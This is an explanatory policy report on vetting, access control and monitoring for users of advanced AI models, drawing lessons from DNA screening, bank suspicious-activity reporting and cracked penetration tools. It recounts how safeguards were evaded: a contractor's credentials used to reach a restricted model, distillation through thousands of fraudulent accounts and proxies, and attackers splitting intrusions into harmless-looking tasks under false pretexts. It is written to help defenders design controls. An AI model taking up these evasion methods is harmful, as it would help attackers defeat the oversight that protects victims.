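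The main limit is again that the policy covers only buyers with federal funding. From October 2027, when it is fully in force, scientists with federal life science grants may buy only from listed sellers, but a person who pays with private money can still use a seller that screens nothing. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to close this gap by merging two pending bills. One bipartisan proposal, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every company that sells to US customers to screen and would test the companies with simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

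Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024 that asked sellers to check orders and customers. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its planned Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US requirements could spread screening further than diplomacy would, because foreign companies want to sell to American laboratories. That would work for companies that depend on the American market, but an attacker could still order from one that does not.

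Even supporters of screening do not expect complete coverage soon. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal of having more than 80 percent of providers screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want sellers and governments to limit what they disclose, so that an attacker cannot easily identify the companies that would let an order through. This secrecy makes sense while some companies' screening remains weak, but it also makes it harder for honest customers and the public to see which companies are screening.

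### One approval for thousands of requests

A developer deciding whether to approve an AI user has much less to examine than a research committee with a protocol or a DNA seller with an exact sequence. The developer sees only the applicant's description of planned work, sometimes supported by a certificate or a past report. A user who sends 50 requests every working day makes about 12,500 a year, and even an honest applicant could not list them in advance.

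Reviewing every request the way a committee reviews a research project would be impractical. At 10 minutes per request, a user who sent just over 12,000 requests a year would take up more than 2,000 hours, or about one full-time reviewer. Developers therefore approve a category of work, and that approval also covers any harmful request in that category.

As a compromise modeled on the DNA sellers' method, a developer could approve ordinary specialist work in advance and ask for a further reason only when a request reaches a more dangerous level. The user would then have to explain one specific task, and a reviewer could ask for a supporting document. This would delay some urgent work. It could also fail in the way the 1918 test suggests, because a classifier that does not recognize a harmless-looking piece of a dangerous project would never prompt the developer to ask for a reason.

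### Checking a stated purpose against later use

A stated purpose can be checked against later use only if it is specific enough to rule out some uses. "Infectious disease research" covers almost everything in virology, but if an applicant says the laboratory is improving a vaccine for one cattle disease, later requests could contradict that claim. However, a narrow statement goes out of date faster, because research often takes unexpected directions.

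Suppose one in 1,000 approved users means harm, and a certain request is five times as common among those users as among honest users with the same stated purpose. After seeing the request, the developer should think the chance of harmful intent is about one in 200. That may justify asking the user about the request, but not accusing them of meaning harm. An attacker who understands this will state a purpose for which honest users make the same requests about as often as attackers do, so the developer learns almost nothing from those requests.

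Evidence from someone else is harder to tailor in this way. In cybersecurity, the owner of a computer system can confirm which machines a penetration tester may attack and on which dates. An attack on any other machine would clearly breach that permission. In biology, a developer could ask for the grant proposal or the committee's approval, which the scientist often had to obtain before requesting access to a model. The user could still do permitted work for a bad reason, but would have to deceive the committee as well as the developer.

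The federal research rules also require scientists to tell the funding agency when a project's aims or key personnel change. An AI developer could likewise let users amend their stated purpose before they start different work. A mismatch between a user's stated purpose and actual use would then be stronger evidence of dishonesty, since an honest user could easily have updated theirs. The developer would have to review the amendments, however, or an attacker could describe each new step as a change of plan.

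No committee approval exists for much of the work people do with AI models. The July 2026 policy does not ban purely computational research, even when it aims to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Review for dangerous gain-of-function work begins when a scientist proposes to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. A developer that asked for a committee's approval at the design stage, when the model's help might matter most, could therefore be asking for a document that the scientist did not yet need.

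## Keeping access with the person who was approved

After a developer approves the right person for the right purpose, it still has to make sure that nobody else uses the approval. Its servers check credentials, and most credentials work for anyone who holds them.

### How approved access spreads

Much account sharing is innocent, as when an approved researcher gives a password to a colleague who has no login and needs an answer before a deadline. Other people share to save money. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes Chinese AI companies that bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. When ten people share an account, the developer sees what looks like one busy customer and has checked at most one of the ten.

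API keys leak because software needs them to run, and anyone who takes an app apart can find a key left inside it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for keys and other secrets. He was one of several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The affiliates also stole a victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers, and one attacker used such a key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. Even a perfect check on the key's owner would not have stopped the attacker. The key did not give access to the most dangerous capabilities, since Anthropic found no use of its Mythos or Fable models in any of the cyberattacks it described.

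Contractors get access through the company that hires them. The AI developer may have vetted that company thoroughly without ever learning the contractor's name.

Resellers spread access on the largest scale. They open or buy many accounts and use software to route each paying customer's request through one of them. The developer sees the reseller's account and has no direct way to tell who wrote the request. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the gray-market versions "transfer stations" and say that Chinese companies use them to evade geographic restrictions. Some other intermediaries that combine many developers' models in one service automatically obscure information about the user.

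### The Mythos leak of April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted it to its Glasswing partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later that a handful of people in a private online forum had begun using the model on the day of the announcement. The forum's members collected information about unreleased AI models.

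One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group used this person's credentials and, helped by details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI, worked out where the model was hosted. The group therefore exploited weaknesses at two outside companies, neither of which was among the defenders Anthropic had chosen.

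The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it had access. Bloomberg's anonymous source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating "a report" of access through a vendor's systems and had found no sign that the activity had spread further. The phrase "a report" suggests that the company learned of the problem from outside. The group reportedly still had access on April 23, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered the story in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*.

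No known attack followed. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used Mythos for harmless tasks and avoided offensive work so that Anthropic would not notice. They were hobbyists, but a criminal who knew the same contractor could have gained access the same way.

Security professionals disagreed about what had failed. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the "controlled release" had broken at its weakest link. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, blamed the size of the group. He estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". His conclusion that China must already have the model doesn't follow, since the forum needed a member with a contractor's login. The Next Web's *Unauthorized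 users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* partly blamed the gap between Anthropic's controls and its vendor's. This seems the most useful diagnosis. Lindner is right that more users mean more leaks, but a stricter limit on customers would not have removed the contractor, who was there to test the model.

### The fraudulent accounts of February 2026

Six weeks before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using its ordinary models through false accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 24,000 such accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The purpose was distillation, or training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude, and the company does not sell Claude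 in China.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to censored questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

The laboratories got around the ban partly through commercial proxy services that resell Claude. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

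Few of the requests would have looked suspicious alone. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaigns stood out because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and were active at the same times. To work out who was responsible, Anthropic compared network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and watched MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

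In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect distillation and tools to detect coordination among accounts. It began sharing technical evidence with other AI developers and cloud companies, and started work on making Claude's answers less useful for training. It also tightened verification for students, startups and security research programs, because these were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Trusted access programs face a similar risk, since making access easier for legitimate users also attracts people who want to pass as legitimate.

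None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Fuller replies came in July, in a dispute over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. On July 21, Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's business with companies, denied rumors that the model was a distilled copy and credited its own architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). By July 23, the White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET). Some independent researchers also saw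 no evidence for the claims about Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

These replies mostly concern how Moonshot built one model and don't settle whether the accounts existed. A model can have an original architecture and still be trained on another model's answers. Anthropic can count accounts on its own servers, so its totals are probably sound. Its evidence about who ran the accounts is harder to judge, because the underlying data is private and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But the NSA, CISA and FBI named all three laboratories in September, and Google had reported similar attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning, with more than 100,000 prompts, according to The Hacker News.

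The February changes did not end the practice. Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which quoted an expert who attributed the accusation to American anxiety about losing the country's lead. Spread evenly, the traffic comes to about 26 exchanges per account per day, fewer than many honest programmers send, so a limit on each account's use would have caught little of it.

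In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing some of its own customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's, which is close to secret resale. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One request came from an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company and included internal code and working access credentials. Anthropic also counted more than 23 million distillation exchanges by Moonshot from May to July and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, according to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not answer a Bloomberg question sent outside office hours. If the accusation is right, many people used Claude without knowing it, and an identity check on the account holder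 would have revealed nothing about them.

### Penetration testing tools in criminal hands

Security companies faced the same problem years earlier with commercial attack software. Penetration testers use Cobalt Strike to control the computers they have broken into, much as a real intruder would. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers before selling them a license. Criminals still obtained copies, removed the license check and shared the cracked versions, and ransomware gangs came to rely on the tool.

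Brute Ratel, a rival product that went on sale in 2020, reached criminals in more than one way. In 2022, researchers at Palo Alto Networks found it in a file that resembled the work of Russian state hackers. Its developer, Chetan Nayak, told the news site BleepingComputer that a customer's disgruntled employee had leaked a license. The head of another security firm told the same site that former members of the Conti ransomware gang had set up fake American companies to buy licenses. Nayak could revoke a license he traced, but by that autumn criminals were also trading a cracked copy that needed no license.

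Legal action later made Cobalt Strike harder to abuse. In March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a health care security association, to disrupt the servers and web addresses that criminals used with cracked copies. Microsoft had linked such copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on health care organizations in over 19 countries. In June 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency led a week of takedowns. Europol said police reported 690 network addresses to internet companies in 27 countries that week and got 593 shut down. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies seen in use had fallen 80 percent in two years.

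That is a substantial success, although the figure is Fortra's own and doesn't measure how many criminals switched to other tools. It also came more than a decade after the product's launch in 2012. An AI developer starts from a better position because it can immediately switch off an account on its own servers, whereas a cracked program keeps working on the criminal's computer. But investigators could find Cobalt Strike by scanning the internet for its servers, while a leaked AI account looks like any other customer's account from the outside.

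### What each countermeasure stops

A passkey replaces the password with a secret that stays on the user's device. When the user signs in, the developer's server sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the website's address, so a signature sent to a fake site won't work on the real one. Many passkeys sync through an online account, which lets their owner copy them to other devices. Others are bound to one device, so an approved user who wants to share access has to hand over that device.

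Even a passkey protects only the sign-in. Afterward, the website gives the browser a token that proves the user has already passed the check, and a thief with a valid token doesn't need the passkey. According to Anthropic, another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of such tokens, belonging to over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours.

Short-lived keys limit how long a copied key is useful. If someone steals a key at a random moment in its seven-day life, it has three and a half days left on average. Weekly expiry would have cut the three-week attack with the stolen key by at least two thirds, unless the thief could obtain new keys. But in another case Anthropic describes, attackers took only about three hours to get from a programmer's stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems. A key has to expire within minutes or an hour to limit attacks that fast.

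Managed devices are computers that the employer configures and controls. If the developer or the employer accepts connections only from these devices, a password alone does not give access from any other computer. The other two measures are caps on users, which limit how many people can have access, and separate approval for each organization, which restricts passing access on to clients or affiliates.

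| Measure | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey bound to a device | Shared, guessed and phished passwords | A borrowed device; a token stolen after sign-in |
| Short-lived keys | Long use of a copied key | Fast attacks; intruders who can issue themselves new keys |
| Managed devices | Use from an outsider's computer | Intruders or relay software on an approved computer |
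| Cap on users | Gradual spread of logins through a company | Several people behind one login |
| One approval per organization | Access for clients and affiliates; thousands of accounts under one company | Front companies that each win approval |

The measures depend on each other. A cap of 25 users can let in 125 people if each user shares a password with four colleagues, but if users must sign in with passkeys bound to their devices, the cap comes close to limiting the number of people. In the Mythos case, a managed computer with such a passkey would probably have kept the rest of the forum out, unless the contractor had let them work through that machine. The developer therefore has to impose the same rules on its suppliers as on its customers. Anthropic's programs now require several of these controls, though for some of them Anthropic relies on the customer's statement that they are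 in place.

Requiring a separate identity for every account hinders resellers more than any of the technical measures. If a borrowed passport and face cost $300, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $6 million to set up, and replacing each banned account would cost another $300. A wealthy laboratory might still pay, and a reseller could put more traffic through fewer accounts, though those accounts would be easier to notice.

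### How many leaks to expect

No developer has published how often approved users leak access, so any calculation needs an assumed rate. Suppose each user has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking access each year, by accident or on purpose, and that leaks are independent. With *n* users and a yearly rate *r*, the expected number of leaks is *rn*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*.

| Approved users | Expected leaks a year | Chance of at least one |
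|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 75 | 0.075 | 7% |
| 250 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 15,000 | 15 | Over 99.99% |

Ten organizations with 25 users each have 250 users in total, while 200 organizations with 75 users each have 15,000. Individual users are equally careful in both groups. At the assumed leak rate, a developer could approve only about 105 people and keep the yearly chance of a leak below 10 percent. Keeping it that low with 15,000 people would require a rate of about one leak per 142,000 users per year, which is hard to imagine in any large workforce.

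The assumed rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. At 0.01 percent, 15,000 users would still produce an average of 1.5 leaks a year, with a 78 percent chance of at least one. The Mythos leak cannot establish the rate, because it is a single case and came through a supplier, which a count of customers would leave out.

The assumption that leaks are independent is also doubtful, because one break-in at a company can expose a whole team's logins. Suppose the 250 users were ten teams of 25, and each team had a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking all its logins together. Each user's risk and the expected number of leaked logins, 0.25 a year, would stay the same. But the chance of any leak in a year would fall from 22 percent to about 1 percent, and each leak would expose 25 logins. For a capability so dangerous that a single leak could be disastrous, assuming independence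 would then overstate the risk.

Not every leak would lead to an attack. If one leak in 100 reached someone willing and able to do serious harm, 15 leaks a year would mean one reaching such a person about every seven years. That rate might be tolerable for help with writing exploits that defenders can patch against, but hardly for help with starting an epidemic.

The size of a tier should therefore depend on the capabilities it unlocks. A developer can admit thousands of people to a tier if it assumes that a few outsiders will always be using it, and excludes any capability too dangerous for them to have. The most dangerous capabilities belong in a tier of dozens of people, or a few hundred at most. Better credentials can substitute for a smaller group up to a point, since halving the leak rate per user reduces the expected number of leaks as much as halving the number of users. Removing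 people who have stopped using their access is probably the least disruptive way to shrink a tier, because defenders lose almost nothing.

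## Monitoring customers after approval

Some approved access will reach people who should not have it, so a provider has to keep checking how customers use it. US banks have long experience with this kind of monitoring.

### From an odd deposit to a report

An invented restaurant shows how the process works:

1. Profile. When the restaurant opens its account, the bank records what it expects to see, such as $5,000 a week in cash deposits and regular payments to staff and food suppliers.

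2. Alert. Software compares transactions with this profile and with known patterns of crime. One week, the restaurant deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four days and wires most of it abroad. A simple rule flags the deposits for falling just below $10,000, and a statistical model flags the unusual wire.

3. Review. An analyst reads the account's history and looks for an innocent explanation. A large catering job might explain the cash but not the wire. Analysts close most alerts at this stage.

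4. Report. If the bank still suspects a crime, it generally has to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) for transactions of $5,000 or more, usually within 30 days. It must not tell the restaurant.

5. Use. The report goes into a database run by FinCEN. An investigator may find it the next day, years later or never.

### How many reports anyone uses

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which are required for cash transactions above $10,000.

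The best-known estimate of how often suspicious activity reports (SARs) lead to follow-up from law enforcement comes from the banking industry. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018 for *Getting to Effectiveness*. They employed more than 14,000 people to comply with the reporting rules. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 19 banks, every 1,000 alerts led to about 40 SARs and one or two inquiries.

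The institute wants lighter rules, and its figure probably understates how many reports are used, because investigators can read a SAR in the database without contacting the bank. The government has not produced a better estimate. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports or whether the reports affect their cases. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which reports were useful, so banks don't learn which ones to stop sending.

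According to FinCEN, people under investigation in five FBI programs, including those for terrorism and complex financial crime, appeared in about 20,000 SARs in fiscal 2025. That is 0.4 percent of the SARs filed that year. The true share that helps investigators must be higher, since other agencies also use the reports and some reports will matter only in future cases.

Currency transaction reports show how a fixed rule can produce more useless reports over time. The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent a year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies looked at only a small percentage of the reports filed.

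### Why banks report too much

A bank can face an enormous fine for missing a money launderer but loses only staff time if it files a useless report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, including one on TD Bank, which had left many transactions unmonitored.

Banks in another Bank Policy Institute survey spent an average of 21.4 hours of staff time on each SAR, compared with FinCEN's estimate of about two hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. But suppose an hour costs $100 and a missed case would bring a $10 million penalty. The report then costs about $2,140, so filing it makes financial sense whenever the chance of a penalty for not filing is greater than about one in 4,700. A bank that reasons this way will report many customers it believes are innocent.

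In a survey by a credit union trade group, 45 percent of respondents said they filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) "defensively", according to CUInsight's *NAFCU’s June Economic & CU Monitor focuses on BSA examinations, SAR filings*. They were trying to satisfy examiners who judged them by the number of reports they filed.

Law enforcement agencies reply that a report can become useful long after a bank files it. An investigator who opens a case in 2026 can search for the suspect's name and find a SAR from 2021 that nobody had read. When GAO asked about doubling the $5,000 threshold, which would have cut SARs by 21 percent in 2018, agencies worried about losing such information. FinCEN also studies old reports in bulk. Its August 2026 analysis of trends in suspected human smuggling drew on 67,540 reports from the previous three years.

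The tax agency's criminal investigators provide the strongest evidence for this reply. The main subject appeared in a SAR in nearly 80 percent of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. Their chief, Guy Ficco, called bank filings "often the first signal that something isn't right". But only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with a filing of any kind, according to FinCEN. The reports seem to help investigators learn about known suspects more often than they reveal new ones.

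This evidence is compatible with the banks' complaint. Most cases can involve a report even if few reports are ever used, because there are millions of reports and only thousands of cases. But the archive is less valuable to an AI developer that wants to prevent a cyberattack or an epidemic, because an old record that could help identify the attacker afterward would come too late to stop the attack.

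The US government has begun to discourage defensive reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that a bank need not file a SAR just because a transaction is close to $10,000, and need not document every decision not to file. FinCEN credits its deregulation as a whole with $10 billion in savings, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026). The 4.8 million SARs filed in fiscal 2025 predate the guidance, so that total doesn't measure its effect. The guidance leaves the penalties for missed cases in place, so banks still have a strong reason to file when in doubt.

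### How AI developers monitor accounts

AI developers monitor conversations in much the same way that banks monitor payments. They keep records of requests and answers, except for customers exempt from data retention. Classifiers scan the messages and block some or flag them for review. Investigators then examine the whole account, including its earlier conversations, network addresses and links to other accounts. If they find misuse, the developer bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve the classifiers.

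Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules, or about 16 a week. It found them using automated safeguards and investigators.

Reviewing whole accounts matters because many harmful projects consist of harmless-looking requests. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a Chinese company that built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play invented people on them. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who thought they were talking to humans. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and investigators recognized the deception only when they looked at the business behind the conversations.

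A blocked request can also lead a company to discover wider evasion of its access rules. In May 2026, a classifier stopped someone from using Claude to write a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator regained access within days.

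### How far misuse had gone

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows both the value of monitoring and its main weakness. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The operators claimed that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work.

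Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September because the activity went on for so long. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. This monitoring probably prevented further break-ins, but by then the group had broken into a handful of its targets, stolen data and, it seems, passed continuing access to other teams.

OpenAI also caught two influence operations after they had reached the public. It announced on October 8, 2026, that it had banned accounts from Russia and Iran whose operators had hidden their locations. The Russian group ran a fake research center in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Iranian group wrote as seven fake journalists. OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point impact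 scale, and they were the first it had reported as high-impact (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

The operators of a Russian influence operation mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to create propaganda, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A classifier that detected only propaganda would have missed most of this activity, even though the progress reports described the operation in detail.

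| Case | How far it had gone before the bans |
|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage, 2025 | About 30 organizations attacked, a handful breached, data stolen |
| Russian influence operation, 2026 | Forged documents online; false claims that drew official denials |
| Iranian influence operation, 2026 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets since July 2025 |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, 2026 | Over a terabyte stolen from one technology company and used to demand a ransom |
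| Missile developers in Yemen, 2026 | A guided rocket test-fired, apparently without success |
| Research on adapting bird flu to mammals, 2026 | Weeks of planning with Anthropic's weakest models; experiments at an early stage |

Anthropic and OpenAI discovered these cases mainly from what the users were doing, rather than through identity checks. The table shows that monitoring can find serious misuse, but it can't show what share of misuse monitoring finds, because Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and nobody can count the ones that monitoring missed.

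In banking, late detection can still undo some of the damage. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to a FinCEN rapid response program in fiscal 2025, and foreign partners froze half of it. AI developers have no such remedy, so fast detection matters more. In one case Anthropic describes, a customer of an unauthorized reseller used Claude to draft a complete grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The classifier let the work through because the application proposed to weaken the virus. If a reviewer had checked the account the next morning, the draft would already have been finished.

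### When permitted work looks like an attack

According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), approved security professionals accept closer monitoring in return for fewer restrictions. But their work is the hardest to monitor, because penetration testers and criminals take the same steps. Both scan a company's network, write an exploit, steal a password and move to another computer. The Chinese espionage group relied mostly on the same free tools that testers use.

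Approval makes the most obvious warning signs nearly useless. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and every attacker asks for a working exploit. If one in 1,000 honest members of the public also asks for one, about half of the people who ask are attackers. In a program for approved penetration testers, where 80 percent of honest users might ask, only about one in 800 of those who ask would be an attacker. To check everyone who asked, the developer would have to investigate about 80 percent of the program's users.

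A good professional record does not rule out misuse either. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he also broke into and extorted. If the claim is true, he could have shown a developer real evidence of legitimate security work. Attackers can also work through an honest member's account. A French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties used stolen API keys for a month, rotating among them so that his requests blended in with their owners'.

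Some behavior still distinguishes attackers from testers. A tester can usually prove that a database is exposed by reading a few records, while a thief wants all of them. A tester has little reason to corrupt a client's backups so that the break-in survives a repair, as the activist did. But some clients pay testers to imitate a full data theft, so a reviewer would need to know the terms of the job as well as which systems the tester may attack.

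The same problem arises in biology. Anthropic found two researchers who used Claude to design toxins and venom-based molecules that could become painkillers or poisons. Its classifier mostly let them continue because it is designed to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that it could offer its most advanced biological capabilities safely only through trusted access programs that also retain data. This seems right, because the developer would know who was asking and could look back at earlier work, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether a qualified scientist was designing a painkiller or a poison.

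### Telling others about a banned customer

A customer who loses an account at one company can go to another. To address this problem, Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets registered financial institutions share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism. It protects them from lawsuits over what they share if they follow its rules. A bank that sees half of a suspicious chain of payments can ask the bank at the other end about the rest.

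Participation is voluntary, and more than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal 2025, up from more than 6,100 a year earlier. About 65,500 SARs that year, or 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned such sharing. Under a companion provision, section 314(a), investigators can ask banks whether they hold accounts for named suspects. In fiscal 2025, investigators asked about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of about nine per name.

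AI developers have similar reasons to share information. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. The operator of the chikungunya platform designed his software to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could see the refusals and the competitor could see the answers, but neither company alone could see the whole project.

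Anthropic shared its findings about that platform with the affected AI companies and with government authorities. After the 2025 espionage campaign, it also notified authorities, other companies and some of the victims. OpenAI passed information about the Russian and Iranian operations to the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny. But these companies largely decide for themselves what to share. Anthropic says it shares information "where appropriate", so outsiders can't tell how many banned users it never reports.

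AI developers' incentives also differ from those of banks. Publishing a case of misuse can make a developer look vigilant, but it also reveals that someone got past its safeguards, and a case it doesn't publish may never come to light. A legal duty to report could correct this, but if it came with large fines for missed cases and no penalty for useless reports, developers would probably report defensively, as banks do.

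Developers must also decide how much to reveal about each user. Anthropic publishes technical details such as web domains and network addresses, which help other companies recognize the same operation until the attacker replaces them. A name would remain useful for longer, but sharing it could make other companies suspect an innocent person. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases because it did not claim they meant harm.

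## Making sure that the vetting is really done

A company that vets its customers pays for the checks and earns nothing from the people it refuses. Banks and AI developers share this conflict of interest. Laboratories have a milder version, because their research is delayed when they cannot clear a worker. Governments have tried to counter it with inspections and fines, but these have often improved the paperwork more than the vetting.

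### What a wrong approval costs

Suppose each applicant would pay an AI developer $20,000 a year, and one in 1,000 would use the access to cause $100 million in damage. Each approval then causes an average of $100,000 in damage. Unless honest applicants' work is worth far more than they pay, society would be better off if the developer refused them all or checked them more carefully. But if the developer expects to bear only 5 percent of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, and victims bear the rest, an approval costs the developer an average of $5,000 and brings in $20,000.

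Developers do have reasons to vet users carefully. An attack traced to an approved account would embarrass the company and could bring strict regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI both began vetting users though no law required it. But these incentives are weaker when nobody can trace the harm to an account, or when customers can go to a competitor that approves them faster.

A government can make vetting compulsory, but an inspector can't easily tell whether an employee thought hard about an applicant. Written policies, completed forms and training records are much easier to check, so a company that wants to pass with little effort will produce those. The result is compliance theater, meaning procedures that satisfy a rule on paper without lowering the risk the rule was meant to reduce. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, a bank employee can copy every customer's passport, as the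 policy requires, and never ask why a florist receives wire transfers from a shell company.

Outside certificates only partly solve the problem. Anthropic, for example, accepts an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence of a security program, but the company seeking the certificate chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor known for failing clients may lose business.

### TD Bank and HSBC

On October 10, 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the rules meant to prevent it. It was the first US bank to plead guilty to a money laundering conspiracy, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion. ABA Banking Journal (2024) lists a criminal fine of $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of $452.4 million and a civil penalty of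 $1.3 billion, with smaller penalties from two other regulators credited against these sums.

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank did not monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, under an anti-money-laundering program that prosecutors said "appeared adequate on paper". The bank had deliberately left most checks and domestic electronic transfers out of its automatic monitoring. It also added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022, even as it introduced new services such as the payment app Zelle. Although its auditors and regulators repeatedly raised concerns, senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget could not grow from year to year even as profits and risks did.

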